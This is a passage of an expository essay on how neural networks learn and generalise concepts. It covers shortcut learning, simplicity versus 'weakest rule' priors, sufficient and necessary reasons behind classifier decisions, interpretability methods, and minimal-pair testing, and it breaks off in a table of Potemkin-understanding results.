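Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) found that language models used a shortcut when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the second sentence usually followed if all its words appeared in the first. McCoy and colleagues wrote pairs where this pattern fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got about 84 per cent right on the ordinary test. On the pairs where the pattern fails,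 it did much worse than guessing because it nearly always answered that the second sentence followed.

Two of them, with Junghyun Min, then trained BERT on the task a hundred times, changing only the random choices made in training. On the ordinary test, all hundred versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0 and 66 per cent. Some versions had learned a much better rule than others, but this difference barely showed in their ordinary test scores.

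Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this "underspecification" and found it in several practical systems. In one case, they trained networks to detect eye disease from retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting point. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test photographs but differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital buying such a camera could not have used the ordinary test scores to choose between the networks.

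These results are from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models make the same mistakes. Developers now train on far more varied data, which removes many accidental patterns, but a more recent experiment suggests that the general problem remains. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, so the network had apparently predicted the orbits by some other method.

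### Preferring the simplest rule

If several rules fit the sample, the learner needs some reason to choose one. The mushroom buyer chooses by keeping every condition that the examples allow. With the tiles, her method would keep "right angles" and correctly reject the rhombus. But if all the squares in the sample happened to be white, it would also keep "white" and wrongly reject a blue square.

A more popular policy is to choose the simplest rule, which often means the one with the shortest description. For the tiles, this would pick the wrong rule, because "equal sides" is shorter than "equal sides and right angles". A rule's length also depends on the language. In a language with a single word for "grue" and none for "green", the rule about grue emeralds is shorter. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) concludes that no appeal to simplicity can justify induction in general, because what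 counts as simple depends on one's perspective and earlier beliefs. Saying that a system prefers simple rules also tells us very little, because any working predictor can be described as favouring simple hypotheses on some measure of length, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out.

Preferences do matter for the learning bound. Before seeing any examples, the learner can give each candidate rule *h* a share *P*(*h*), with the shares adding to 1. If we repeat the derivation but allot each rule only its share of δ, the bound for the rule the learner ends up with is *m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)). Equal shares give the original bound. For ε = δ = 0.05, a rule with a share of one in a thousand needs 199 examples, and a rule with a share of one in a billion needs 475.

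This derivation doesn't require the favoured rules to be short. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes a similar point, and asks why the simplest theory should be a better bet than the one whose statement has the fewest letter e's. A learner who gave large shares to rules with few e's would get an equally valid bound, and a useful one if the rules that fit the world happened to have few e's.

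This may help explain why networks with vast numbers of possible settings often do well on new cases. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), common ways of building and training networks strongly favour simple, structured rules. These rules then play much the same role as the short list of candidates in the original bound. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites a theorem that for every learning method there is some distribution on which it will probably do badly. A preference for simple rules therefore works only where simple rules fit the cases. Even there, the improved bound covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training cases.

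### Preferring the weakest rule

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, propose another way to choose. They describe a task by the situations in which a system has to act and the outcomes that count as success. The extensional definition of the task lists every successful outcome, joined by "or", while the intensional definition states only the rules. For chess, the extensional definition would list every possible game, and the intensional definition could be the rules of chess. Given the situations, one can rebuild the list from the rules.

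A learner normally sees only some of the successful outcomes. It can memorise them, but then it has no answer for a situation it hasn't memorised. It can instead look for a rule that is necessary and sufficient to reproduce the examples. Several rules may do this, and Bennett and Maruyama recommend the weakest, meaning the one that constrains no more than it has to. They call this the intensional solution. They argue that it will also be the rule for the whole task if the examples are representative enough.

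They cite GPT-3 as an example of memorising. Asked to solve *x* + 4 = 10, it answered 6, but for *x* + 40000 = 100000 it answered 50000. They take this to show that it had not understood arithmetic.

In *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) argue that people will not be able to trust systems that learn only correlations, however accurate those systems become, because trusting something so complicated requires knowing its intent. They also say that a learner can't generalize from a few ethical decisions to the full range without first identifying the concept that covers them all.

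That last claim is too strong. A learner can get every case right with a rule that only has the same extension. For example, someone can pick out the triangular figures by counting sides rather than angles. It is fair to say that a bare list of examples won't be enough. But their argument depends mostly on the sample being "representative enough", as the learning bound depends mostly on new cases coming from "the same distribution". A sample without rhombuses is not representative of four-sided figures, and the learner can't find that out from the sample.

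Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, tried to prove that weakness is the right criterion for choosing a rule. He measures a rule's weakness by counting the more detailed statements compatible with it. A short rule isn't necessarily weak, since "All things are blue crabs" rules out nearly everything. A long statement may also rule out almost nothing.

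His proof counts the ways a known task might extend to a larger one. Suppose there are ten possible decisions outside the known task. Each could be part of the larger task or not, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible extensions. By the proof's count, a rule that permits eight of the ten decisions carries over to 2⁸ = 256 of these, and a rule that permits five carries over to only 2⁵ = 32. If all extensions are equally likely, the weaker, more permissive rule is eight times as likely to carry over.

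Bennett also ran a small experiment. A program had to fill in a missing digit in strings of eight binary digits, which recorded sums or products. There were sixteen correct strings for each operation, and the program saw only some of them. It then found both the weakest and the shortest rule that fitted what it had seen. Bennett counted a success when a rule reproduced all sixteen strings and nothing else. These were the success rates:

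| Strings seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did clearly better than the shortest rule when the program had seen most of the strings. With six strings, the two rules did about equally well on addition. On multiplication the weakest rule succeeded five times as often, but the success rates were only 5 per cent and 1 per cent, with margins of error of about 3 points and 1 point. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) describes the weakest rule as beating the shortest by 110 to 500 per cent. The weakest rule's success rate was 1.1 to 5 times the shortest rule's, which is an improvement of 10 to 400 per cent.

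### Objections to choosing the weakest rule

Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is hard to accept. If every way of sorting the unseen tiles were equally likely, the foreman could learn nothing about the next tile from the ones he had already seen, and no policy would help him sort it. People learn from examples because they expect some patterns and not others. The proof shows what to do in a world without such patterns, so its advice may not be good in ours.

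The rhombus gives a more specific reason for doubt. "Equal sides" is a weaker rule for squares than "equal sides and right angles" because it lets more tiles in, so the weakest rule that fits the workshop's sample accepts the rhombus. Choosing the weakest rule would also drop "white" if all the squares in the sample were white, and that would be correct. Nobody can tell from the sample alone whether a condition is part of the concept and should be kept, or is an accident of the sample and should be dropped.

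Gabriel Simmons raised a different objection, to the definition of a correct rule. His *A Reply to "Is Complexity An Illusion?"* (2024) responds to Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), which uses the same approach. Simmons considers about the simplest possible sorting task, labelling a red box "red" and a blue box "blue". He represents it with four facts: the box is red, the box is blue, the label is "red", and the label is "blue". In Bennett's system, a rule is a set of facts that someone asserts together, and a correct rule allows exactly the right combinations.

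None of the sixteen possible rules is correct. A rule that asserts nothing allows a red box with the label "blue". A rule that asserts the label "red" excludes a blue box with its proper label. The other rules fail in similar ways, as Simmons confirmed with a short program. A set of facts asserted together can't express the intended rule, "if it is red, say 'red', and if it is blue, say 'blue'".

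Simmons suggests using several statements as a rule, one for each label. Another remedy would be to allow more complicated facts, such as "the box is red and the label is 'red', or the box is blue and the label is 'blue'". Bennett's experiment allowed statements with "or". But weakness depends on how many statements the language contains, so adding new ones can change which rule is weakest and therefore which is chosen, just as the choice of language did with "green" and "grue".

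Bennett's later paper renames weakness "freedom", because people disliked the old name, and applies it to networks that generate several acceptable outputs. If a network permits *a* different outputs in some situation, it can narrow them down to any of 2^*a* − 1 non-empty subsets. Its freedom is the product of these numbers over all situations. A network that permits one output in one situation and three in another has a freedom of 1 × 7 = 7.

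On this measure, a classifier that gives each case exactly one label has a freedom of 1, whatever the labels are. The rules "equal sides" and "equal sides and right angles" both give each tile one label, so they score the same. The measure is better suited to tasks such as drawing pictures, where many outputs are acceptable and a network may wrongly produce only one.

Bennett reports that when conditions changed after the networks had been chosen, choosing them by their freedom worked better than choosing them by their score on held-back examples in 29 of 30 comparisons. This is better evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because it involves trained networks and a change in conditions. But the method that measured freedom also had access to unlabelled cases from the new setting, which may account for some of its success. Unlabelled cases can be very informative. If the foreman looks through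 the supplier's next delivery and finds tiles with equal sides and slanted corners, he knows that his two rules disagree about them, and he only has to ask someone whether one of those tiles is a square.

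## Comparing the conditions two systems use

Two sorters that disagree on even one tile use different rules. If they have agreed on every tile so far, someone has to examine how each one works, after first deciding what to compare. Arbital's *Intension vs. extension*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI, takes the intension of a cat classifier to be the network itself, including its weights and the rules for passing numbers through it. By that standard, two networks that began training with different random weights would almost never share an intension, even if both identified cats by the shape of their ears. So a useful comparison has to ignore some of this detail.

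One can compare the features that two sorters rely on, such as side lengths or background colour. But sorters can combine the same features differently, as "equal sides and right angles" and "equal sides or right angles" do. So one can also compare their rules, where a rule assigns an answer to every possible case. Sorters with the same rule may still use different algorithms, or series of steps. For example, one may measure the sides before the angles, and the other the angles before the sides. Sorters can also differ in which cases they treat as alike. Two sorters may both reject a slightly slanted tile, while one scores it nearly the same as a square and the other scores it the same as an oblong.

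The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the steps it takes, and how its hardware carries out those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this distinction to separate two standards for explaining a network. An explanation has "behavioural faithfulness" if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has "explanatory faithfulness" if its steps also match those inside the network. A researcher who wants to know whether a network counts corners or sides needs an explanation that meets the second standard.

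### A classifier with three features

Anyone can work out the conditions of a small enough classifier by hand. Suppose a workshop photographs its four-sided tiles, and a classifier records whether each tile has equal sides (S), whether it has right angles (A) and whether it is on a blue tray (C). The staff usually put squares on the blue tray. The classifier labels a tile "square" when S is true and at least one of A and C is true. The table shows how it labels a hundred tiles.

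| Equal sides (S) | Right angles (A) | Blue tray (C) | Tiles | Classifier | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 36 | square | square |
| yes | yes | no | 4 | square | square |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | square | not square |
| yes | no | no | 8 | not square | not square |
| no | yes | yes | 10 | not square | not square |
| no | yes | no | 40 | not square | not square |
| no | no | either | 0 | not square | not square |

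To find the conditions that guarantee the label "square", we can fix some of the features and let the others vary:

1. S is not enough alone, because the classifier rejects an equal-sided tile with slanted corners if it is off the tray.
2. A and C are not enough, alone or together, because the classifier rejects every tile with unequal sides.
3. S and A are enough together, because the classifier then accepts the tile on or off the tray.
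4. S and C are enough together, because the classifier then accepts the tile whatever its angles.
5. S, A and C are also enough, but this set is not minimal because it contains smaller sets that are enough.

The minimal sufficient conditions are therefore {S, A} and {S, C}. S is in both, so it is necessary, and the classifier never accepts a tile without equal sides. Neither A nor C is necessary, but a tile must have at least one.

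The definition of a square has only one minimal sufficient condition, {S, A}, and both its members are necessary. The classifier differs from the definition only on rhombuses on blue trays, so it does better than the foreman's rule "equal sides", which accepts every rhombus. However, the classifier's condition has an either-or form, which the classical view of concepts excludes.

### Reasons for a single verdict

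Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, analyse classifiers one decision at a time. They define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of a case's own features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. In their example, a college admits applicants who have passed an entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has worked, but his grades are not high. There are therefore two sufficient reasons for admitting him, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience. A feature is necessary for a decision if it is in every sufficient reason, as passing the exam is here.

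A feature can be necessary for one decision and not for another. For a square off the tray, the only sufficient reason is {S, A}, so the right angles are necessary. For a square on the tray, {S, C} is also a sufficient reason, so the right angles are not necessary. Someone who examined only squares off the tray would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the definition.

The reasons for rejecting a tile can also reveal the extra condition. Under the definition, slanted corners are enough to reject a rhombus. The classifier rejects it only if the tray is also absent, so its reason is different even when its verdict is right. Darwiche and Hirth likewise note that examining a classifier's reasons for an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased.

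Removing one necessary feature always reverses the decision, but removing two may not. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that accepts a case with X, Y and Z, and also a case with Z but neither X nor Y. If a case has all three features, each is necessary for accepting it, but the classifier would still accept the case, for a different reason, if both X and Y were removed. So a feature that is necessary for a decision may not be a requirement of the category.

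A necessary reason can also be a choice between features. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes an applicant with a low test score and middling grades who failed both an essay and an interview. Failing the essay and interview is enough for rejection, and so is failing the interview with a low score and middling grades. The failed interview is a necessary reason by itself. "Low score or failed essay" is also a necessary reason, because correcting both would undermine both sufficient reasons. For a square on the blue tray, the corresponding necessary reasons are "equal sides" and "right angles or blue tray".

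### How necessary a feature is

Most classifiers' conditions are not strictly necessary or sufficient, so researchers also measure necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines a feature's probability of sufficiency as the share of cases with the feature that get a certain label, and its probability of necessity as the share of cases with that label that have the feature. The classifier accepts 38 of the 48 tiles on the blue tray, so being on the tray is sufficient for acceptance with probability 0.79. Of the 42 tiles it accepts, 40 have right angles, so having right angles is necessary with probability 0.95.

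These figures show how often a feature and a label occur together, but not what would happen if someone changed the feature. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that do concern such changes, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, develop them further. For a feature *x* and an outcome *y*:

- The probability of necessity is the probability that *y* would not have happened without *x*, given that both *x* and *y* happened.
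- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that *y* would have happened with *x*, given that neither happened.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that *y* would happen with *x* and would not happen without it.

Suppose someone slants the corners of each accepted right-angled tile but keeps its sides equal. The classifier still accepts the 36 tiles on the tray and rejects the other four, so by Pearl's definition, right angles are necessary with probability 4/40, or 0.10. They are sufficient with probability 1, since the classifier would accept all eight of the slanted tiles it now rejects if someone straightened their corners. The classifier would accept the four squares and eight rhombuses off the tray if they had right angles and reject them if they didn't, so the probability that right angles are both necessary and sufficient is 12/100, or 0.12.

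For the definition of a square, the probability that right angles are necessary is 1, and the combined probability is 0.50. The classifier and the definition agree on 98 of the 100 tiles, but they depend on right angles to very different degrees.

For people, these probabilities are usually hard to find, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if she had not taken it. Tian and Pearl explain that frequencies alone generally don't determine these probabilities, but can set limits on them. Suppose 30 per cent of people exposed to a chemical fall ill and 10 per cent of other people do, and no other difference between the groups affects the comparison. Then at least two-thirds of the exposed people who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure.

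A classifier is easier to study because an engineer can run it on both versions of the same tile. Comparing acceptance rates instead would mislead her here. The classifier accepts 40 of the 90 tiles with right angles and 2 of the 10 without, a difference of 0.24. That is twice the correct figure of 0.12, because every slanted tile in this sample happens to have equal sides.

Researchers now use the combined probability to judge explanations of particular predictions. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) applies it to data recorded over time. An explanation marks some stretches of a recording, and it scores well if the marked stretches alone preserve the model's prediction and removing them changes it. In the same test on a square on the blue tray, {S, A} passes because those two features are enough for the classifier to accept the tile, and it rejects the tile without them. {S, C} also passes, so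 a perfect score doesn't mean that an explanation has found everything the classifier responds to.

### Why exact conditions are hard to find in large networks

Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A small picture with 784 black-or-white pixels has about 10²³⁶ combinations, so nobody can list them all in a table like the one for the tiles.

A network with a single layer adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so there is a shortcut for checking whether some features are sufficient. One can fix those features and set every other feature to whichever value lowers the total most. If the network still accepts the case, no other setting can make it reject the case. This doesn't work for a network with several layers, where the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others.

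Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that for single-layer networks, a computer can both check a sufficient reason and find a smallest one in a time that grows moderately with the number of features. For networks with more layers, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a proposed reason, but no known method can confirm every correct one in a time that grows moderately. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder still, and theorists believe it would remain hard even for someone who could check any proposed reason instantly. These results describe the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to analyse.

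A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change to certain pixels, up to a chosen size, will alter a network's answer. It may succeed, find a counterexample or run out of time, leaving a pixel undecided. Verifiers can handle some fairly large networks, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that optimal explanations of this kind were difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units. Older methods also count every undecided pixel as part of the explanation. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 such units, the resulting explanation covered much of the picture. The paper's new method reports undecided pixels separately from those for which the verifier found a counterexample. The pixels with counterexamples were few and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit.

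That is progress, but it doesn't give a definition. The guarantee covers only changes up to the chosen size, and the conditions are about pixels, so a person still has to work out whether those conditions amount to "equal sides". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. Its method needs far fewer verifier runs than the worst case, but only for networks whose features interact in a restricted way.

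### Looking for concepts inside a network

Researchers who study large networks usually give up on finding exact conditions and look for familiar concepts in the activations. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes several kinds of feature that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes: the shapes that define them; cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; textures that people ignore but that are typical of sweaters everywhere; and incidental details of the training pictures, such as their backgrounds. He thinks networks use all of these.

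Freiesleben proposes two criteria for when part of a network represents a concept. "Coactivation" means that the part is active when the concept applies. "Functional role" means that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot add without it.

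#### Network dissection

Freiesleben uses these criteria to criticise a well-known method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Bau and colleagues collected pictures in which people had outlined things such as lamps, wheels and grass. For each unit in a network, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then divided the area shared by the marked places and an outlined concept by the total area covered by either. If a unit marks 100 points, the concept covers 100 and they share ten, the score is 10/190, or about 0.05. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

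Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues display score about 0.30. In their most interpretable network, ResNet, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept, and up to 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors.

Bau and colleagues give a reason not to worry about the exact threshold, since changing it alters how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That justifies using the score to compare networks, but it doesn't justify calling a unit with a score of 0.05 an aeroplane detector. A low score can still reflect a closer match than it suggests. If a unit and a concept each covered 0.5 per cent of the pictures at random, their score would be about 0.0025, so 0.04 is sixteen times what chance would give. And since a unit marks so few places, it can't score much above 0.10 for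 something that fills 5 per cent of the pictures, even if every place it marks is correct.

The method also tests only coactivation. In a 2018 follow-up study, Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed units and measured the effect. Freiesleben reports that overall performance changed little, while performance on individual classes fell by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts, and expects that removing all 37 aeroplane units would only slightly reduce ResNet's ability to recognise aeroplanes.

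The tile classifier shows why a small loss after disabling a feature is weak evidence that the feature is unimportant. If an engineer disables the classifier's input for right angles, it still accepts 36 of the 40 squares, a loss of 10 per cent. If she disables only its input for the blue tray, it still accepts all 40. If she disables both, it accepts none. Each feature makes up for the loss of the other, and 37 aeroplane units might do the same. Testing this requires removing them together, as Bau and colleagues later did with the tree units in their picture generator. Freiesleben makes the stronger point that a concept may be spread over many units, so searching for a single unit that represents it may be misguided.

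#### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a concept in the combined activity of a whole layer. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space where each unit's activation is one coordinate. A simple classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped".

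The researcher next takes pictures of zebras and calculates whether moving their activations slightly in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". If *h* is the score and *v* is the vector, the effect is ∇*h* · *v*, the rate at which *h* changes along *v*. The test result is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive, so it is 0.9 if the rate is positive for 90 of 100 pictures.

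Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They reject a concept unless its results differ consistently from 0.5. By this test, one widely used network relied on red to recognize fire engines and on stripes to recognize zebras.

A harder problem is that the concept comes from a set of examples. Freiesleben imagines a researcher who wants a vector for "basketball", but basketballs are the only orange things in her collection, so her vector may stand for "orange" instead. The 500 repetitions don't guard against this, because orange is also a real property that the network may use consistently. Something similar happened when Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps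 because executives wear suits.

The researcher is in the same position as the teacher in Yudkowsky's tiger example. Kim and colleagues' method allows her to compare two concepts directly, so she could contrast basketballs with oranges. That would rule out colour, but the new vector might stand for a rubbery texture or a gymnasium floor. Each new contrast excludes only the alternatives she has thought of. Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial pictures, but thinks this would only partly solve the problem. The method also can't reveal a feature for which nobody can supply examples, such as the textures that people ignore.

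### Equal outputs from different workings

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compared two networks that give the same answers but differ inside. They rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit held a mixture of the old ones. The next layer could reverse the rotation exactly, so the network's answers stayed the same for every picture. But the rotated layer's units matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original units did.

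The rotated network has the same information and only stores it differently, so it would be odd to say that it sorts by different conditions. A strict reading of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard would still count it as different, because that standard requires the activations in an explanation to closely match those in the network at each layer. One could translate the activations before comparing them, but the translation has to be fairly simple. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any network can be matched with almost any algorithm if translations can be arbitrarily complicated.

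#### Adding on a clock face

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same task can differ in their algorithms, not just in storage. They trained small networks to add the way people add hours, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. The networks used 59 numbers instead of 12, but a clock face is enough to explain the two algorithms.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. In the "pizza" algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a clock face. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 1 and 3 add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and so do 8 and 8. The midpoint of the first pair lies towards 2, and the midpoint of the second is at 8, directly opposite 2. The midpoint doesn't identify the total when the two numbers are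 opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the totals are different. The networks handled such cases by arranging the numbers in different orders on several circles and combining the results.

With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 sums, so a researcher can check them all. Networks of either kind can get every sum right, even though their algorithms differ. Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart partly by how strongly a network favoured the correct answer, which varied with the distance between the two numbers under the pizza algorithm but hardly varied under the clock algorithm. Small changes to a network's design could decide which algorithm it learned, and some networks used both at once.

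#### Two networks that draw one skull

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of networks that draw the same pictures. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a point and giving its colour. The first set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new ones from them. Kumar and colleagues trained the second set to draw those pictures in the usual way, by reducing errors.

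The two kinds of network drew practically the same skull, but changing their weights had different effects. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another closed one of its eyes. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the picture in ways that didn't match the skull's parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that large models have it too.

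The evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture, so it supports that suspicion only weakly. It does show that one network can reproduce all of another's outputs without copying its internal organisation. The difference matters in practice when someone wants to alter the picture, for example by opening a skull's mouth.

#### Categories without typicality

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on a different level, the similarities among cases. They used ratings of category members that Rosch, and McCloskey and Glucksberg, collected in the 1970s. When they grouped items by the models' internal representations of the words, the groups matched human categories better than chance. But the representations matched people's judgments of typicality much less closely. An item that people rated a very good example of a bird was not reliably closer to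 the word "bird" in the model than a poor example was.

A system could therefore classify both a penguin and a robin as birds without treating the robin as the better example. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, though, because closeness to the category's name is a rough proxy for typicality. A model might do better if asked to rate how typical each bird is.

#### The tools differ too

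Comparing large models is also difficult because the tools can introduce differences of their own. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, that by 2024 such tools could extract features from models with billions of parameters, but they list the instability of these features among the tools' problems. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points could share as few as 30 per cent of their features. A researcher who finds different features in two models therefore first needs to know how many differences she would have found by analysing one model twice.

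Barez and colleagues think knowledge of how models work has lagged behind what they can do, and warn that a partial or mistaken account can create false confidence. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that matter most for safety. Hope for these methods rests partly on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. If the conjecture is false for some network, a comparison in human terms will leave out part of what that network does.

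### How much similarity is needed

People also differ in the mental steps they use to reach the same answer. One clerk may add 8 and 7 from memory, while another takes 2 from the 7 to make 10 and then adds the remaining 5. Their employer has no reason to care which method they use, so it would be arbitrary for her to require a machine to use either one.

This comparison is fair when someone can check the whole range of cases. If a network gets all 3,481 sums right and nobody changes it, using the pizza algorithm can't make it get any of them wrong later. But nobody can check every possible picture of a tile or every possible X-ray, so knowing which features a classifier uses helps predict where it will fail. For instance, the tile classifier depends little on right angles, which is a reason to expect errors if the supplier sends more rhombuses and the staff put them on the blue tray.

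Agreement between two people also tends to be better evidence about new cases than the same amount of agreement between a person and a network. People have similar eyes and similar upbringings, and they correct each other, so one person's mistakes are a fair guide to another's. A radiologist who has worked with many colleagues knows roughly which scans they find difficult. She has less reason to expect a classifier to make mistakes on the same scans, since it may be using a hospital's metal marker or a texture she can't see. This is a difference of degree, and people who share a background can still disagree, as philosophers did about Henry and the barn.

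Similarities among cases matter when some mistakes are worse than others. Freiesleben notes that someone might reasonably think it less bad to mistake a leopard for a cheetah than for an elephant. Two classifiers with the same number of errors can differ greatly in how bad those errors are. If a user relies on borderline verdicts, it may also be important that she and the system classify roughly the same cases as doubtful.

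The grasp claim also requires deciding which internal differences amount to a difference in concepts. The clock and pizza networks compute the same total from the same two numbers by different steps, and it seems natural to say that both add. Someone who counts corners and someone who counts sides also reach the same verdicts about triangles, but they respond to different features. That is some reason to treat a difference in features as a difference in concepts, while allowing that people and machines can apply one concept by different steps.

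## Testing learned systems with definitions and cases

A tester can ask a language model what it counts as a haiku, which isn't possible with an X-ray classifier that detects pneumonia. Like Socrates questioning Euthyphro, the tester can ask for the defining conditions and then try them on cases. Unlike Socrates, the tester often knows the definition already and wants to find out whether the model's verdicts depend on it.

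### Stating, sorting and minimal pairs

Leap years are a convenient example because they have an exact definition that is easy to get only partly right. In the modern calendar, a year is a leap year if and only if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400.

A tester can ask a system to state a concept's defining conditions. A correct answer shows that the system can produce the definition, which it may have picked up from a text. A wrong answer doesn't show that the system will classify cases badly, since people recognize games and furniture very well without being able to define them.

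The tester can also give the system some years and ask which are leap years. The system's score estimates how often it will be right on similar years. But if all the years fall between 1901 and 2099, the rule "divisible by 4" is enough to classify them all correctly, because the only year in that range divisible by 100 is 2000, which is a leap year. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show whether the system uses the rest of the definition.

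Minimal pairs can show this. A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one condition and are otherwise as alike as possible. For example, 2096 and 2100 are both divisible by 4, but only 2100 is divisible by 100, so 2096 is a leap year and 2100 is not. In a second pair, 2000 and 2100 are both divisible by 100, but only 2000 is divisible by 400, so 2000 is a leap year. The rule "divisible by 4" accepts all three years, so it gets 2100 wrong in both pairs. Testers usually give credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. A system that accepts everything then passes no pairs, although it gets half the cases right, and a system that guesses at random passes a quarter of the pairs.

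To test whether a system treats a condition as necessary, the tester compares a case that meets all the conditions with one that lacks only that condition, and the verdict should change. To test whether it treats the conditions as sufficient, the tester keeps them all and changes something else, for example by writing the year in words, and the verdict should stay the same. One pair of cases is not enough, because the system may sometimes accept something else in place of a condition. The tile classifier that accepted rhombuses on a blue tray would pass a test that removed the right angles from a tile elsewhere, but fail the same test with the tile on the tray. Pairs also test only the conditions that someone has thought of.

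In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed doing this for language tests in general. They asked experts to make small changes to existing test questions, usually so that the right answer changed, and called the resulting groups "contrast sets". On ten datasets, models did worse on the changed questions than on the originals, in some cases by about 25 percentage points.

For *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick built minimal pairs from artificial pictures. Each picture belonged to one of 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", and each class combined a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy outline. A program could redraw a picture with only one of these changed. Lovering and Pavlick checked whether the networks' verdicts followed the right features, and also ran three tests on the networks' internal states, based on Fodor's account of concepts.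 They tested whether a network represented a feature in the same way in every picture, whether removing one feature left the others intact, and whether removing it changed the verdict as it should. The networks did well on everything except the last test, which left it unclear whether the features the researchers had found caused the verdicts.

### Correct definitions and poor use

A language model can state a definition and fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades made to look like real villages.

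Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers themselves judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct. They then gave the models classification, generation and editing tasks. In classification, a model had to determine whether an example fell under the concept. In generation, it had to produce an example that met extra constraints, such as a game with a certain number of players. In editing, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fall under the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

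The table shows how often each model failed at these tasks, counting only concepts it had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
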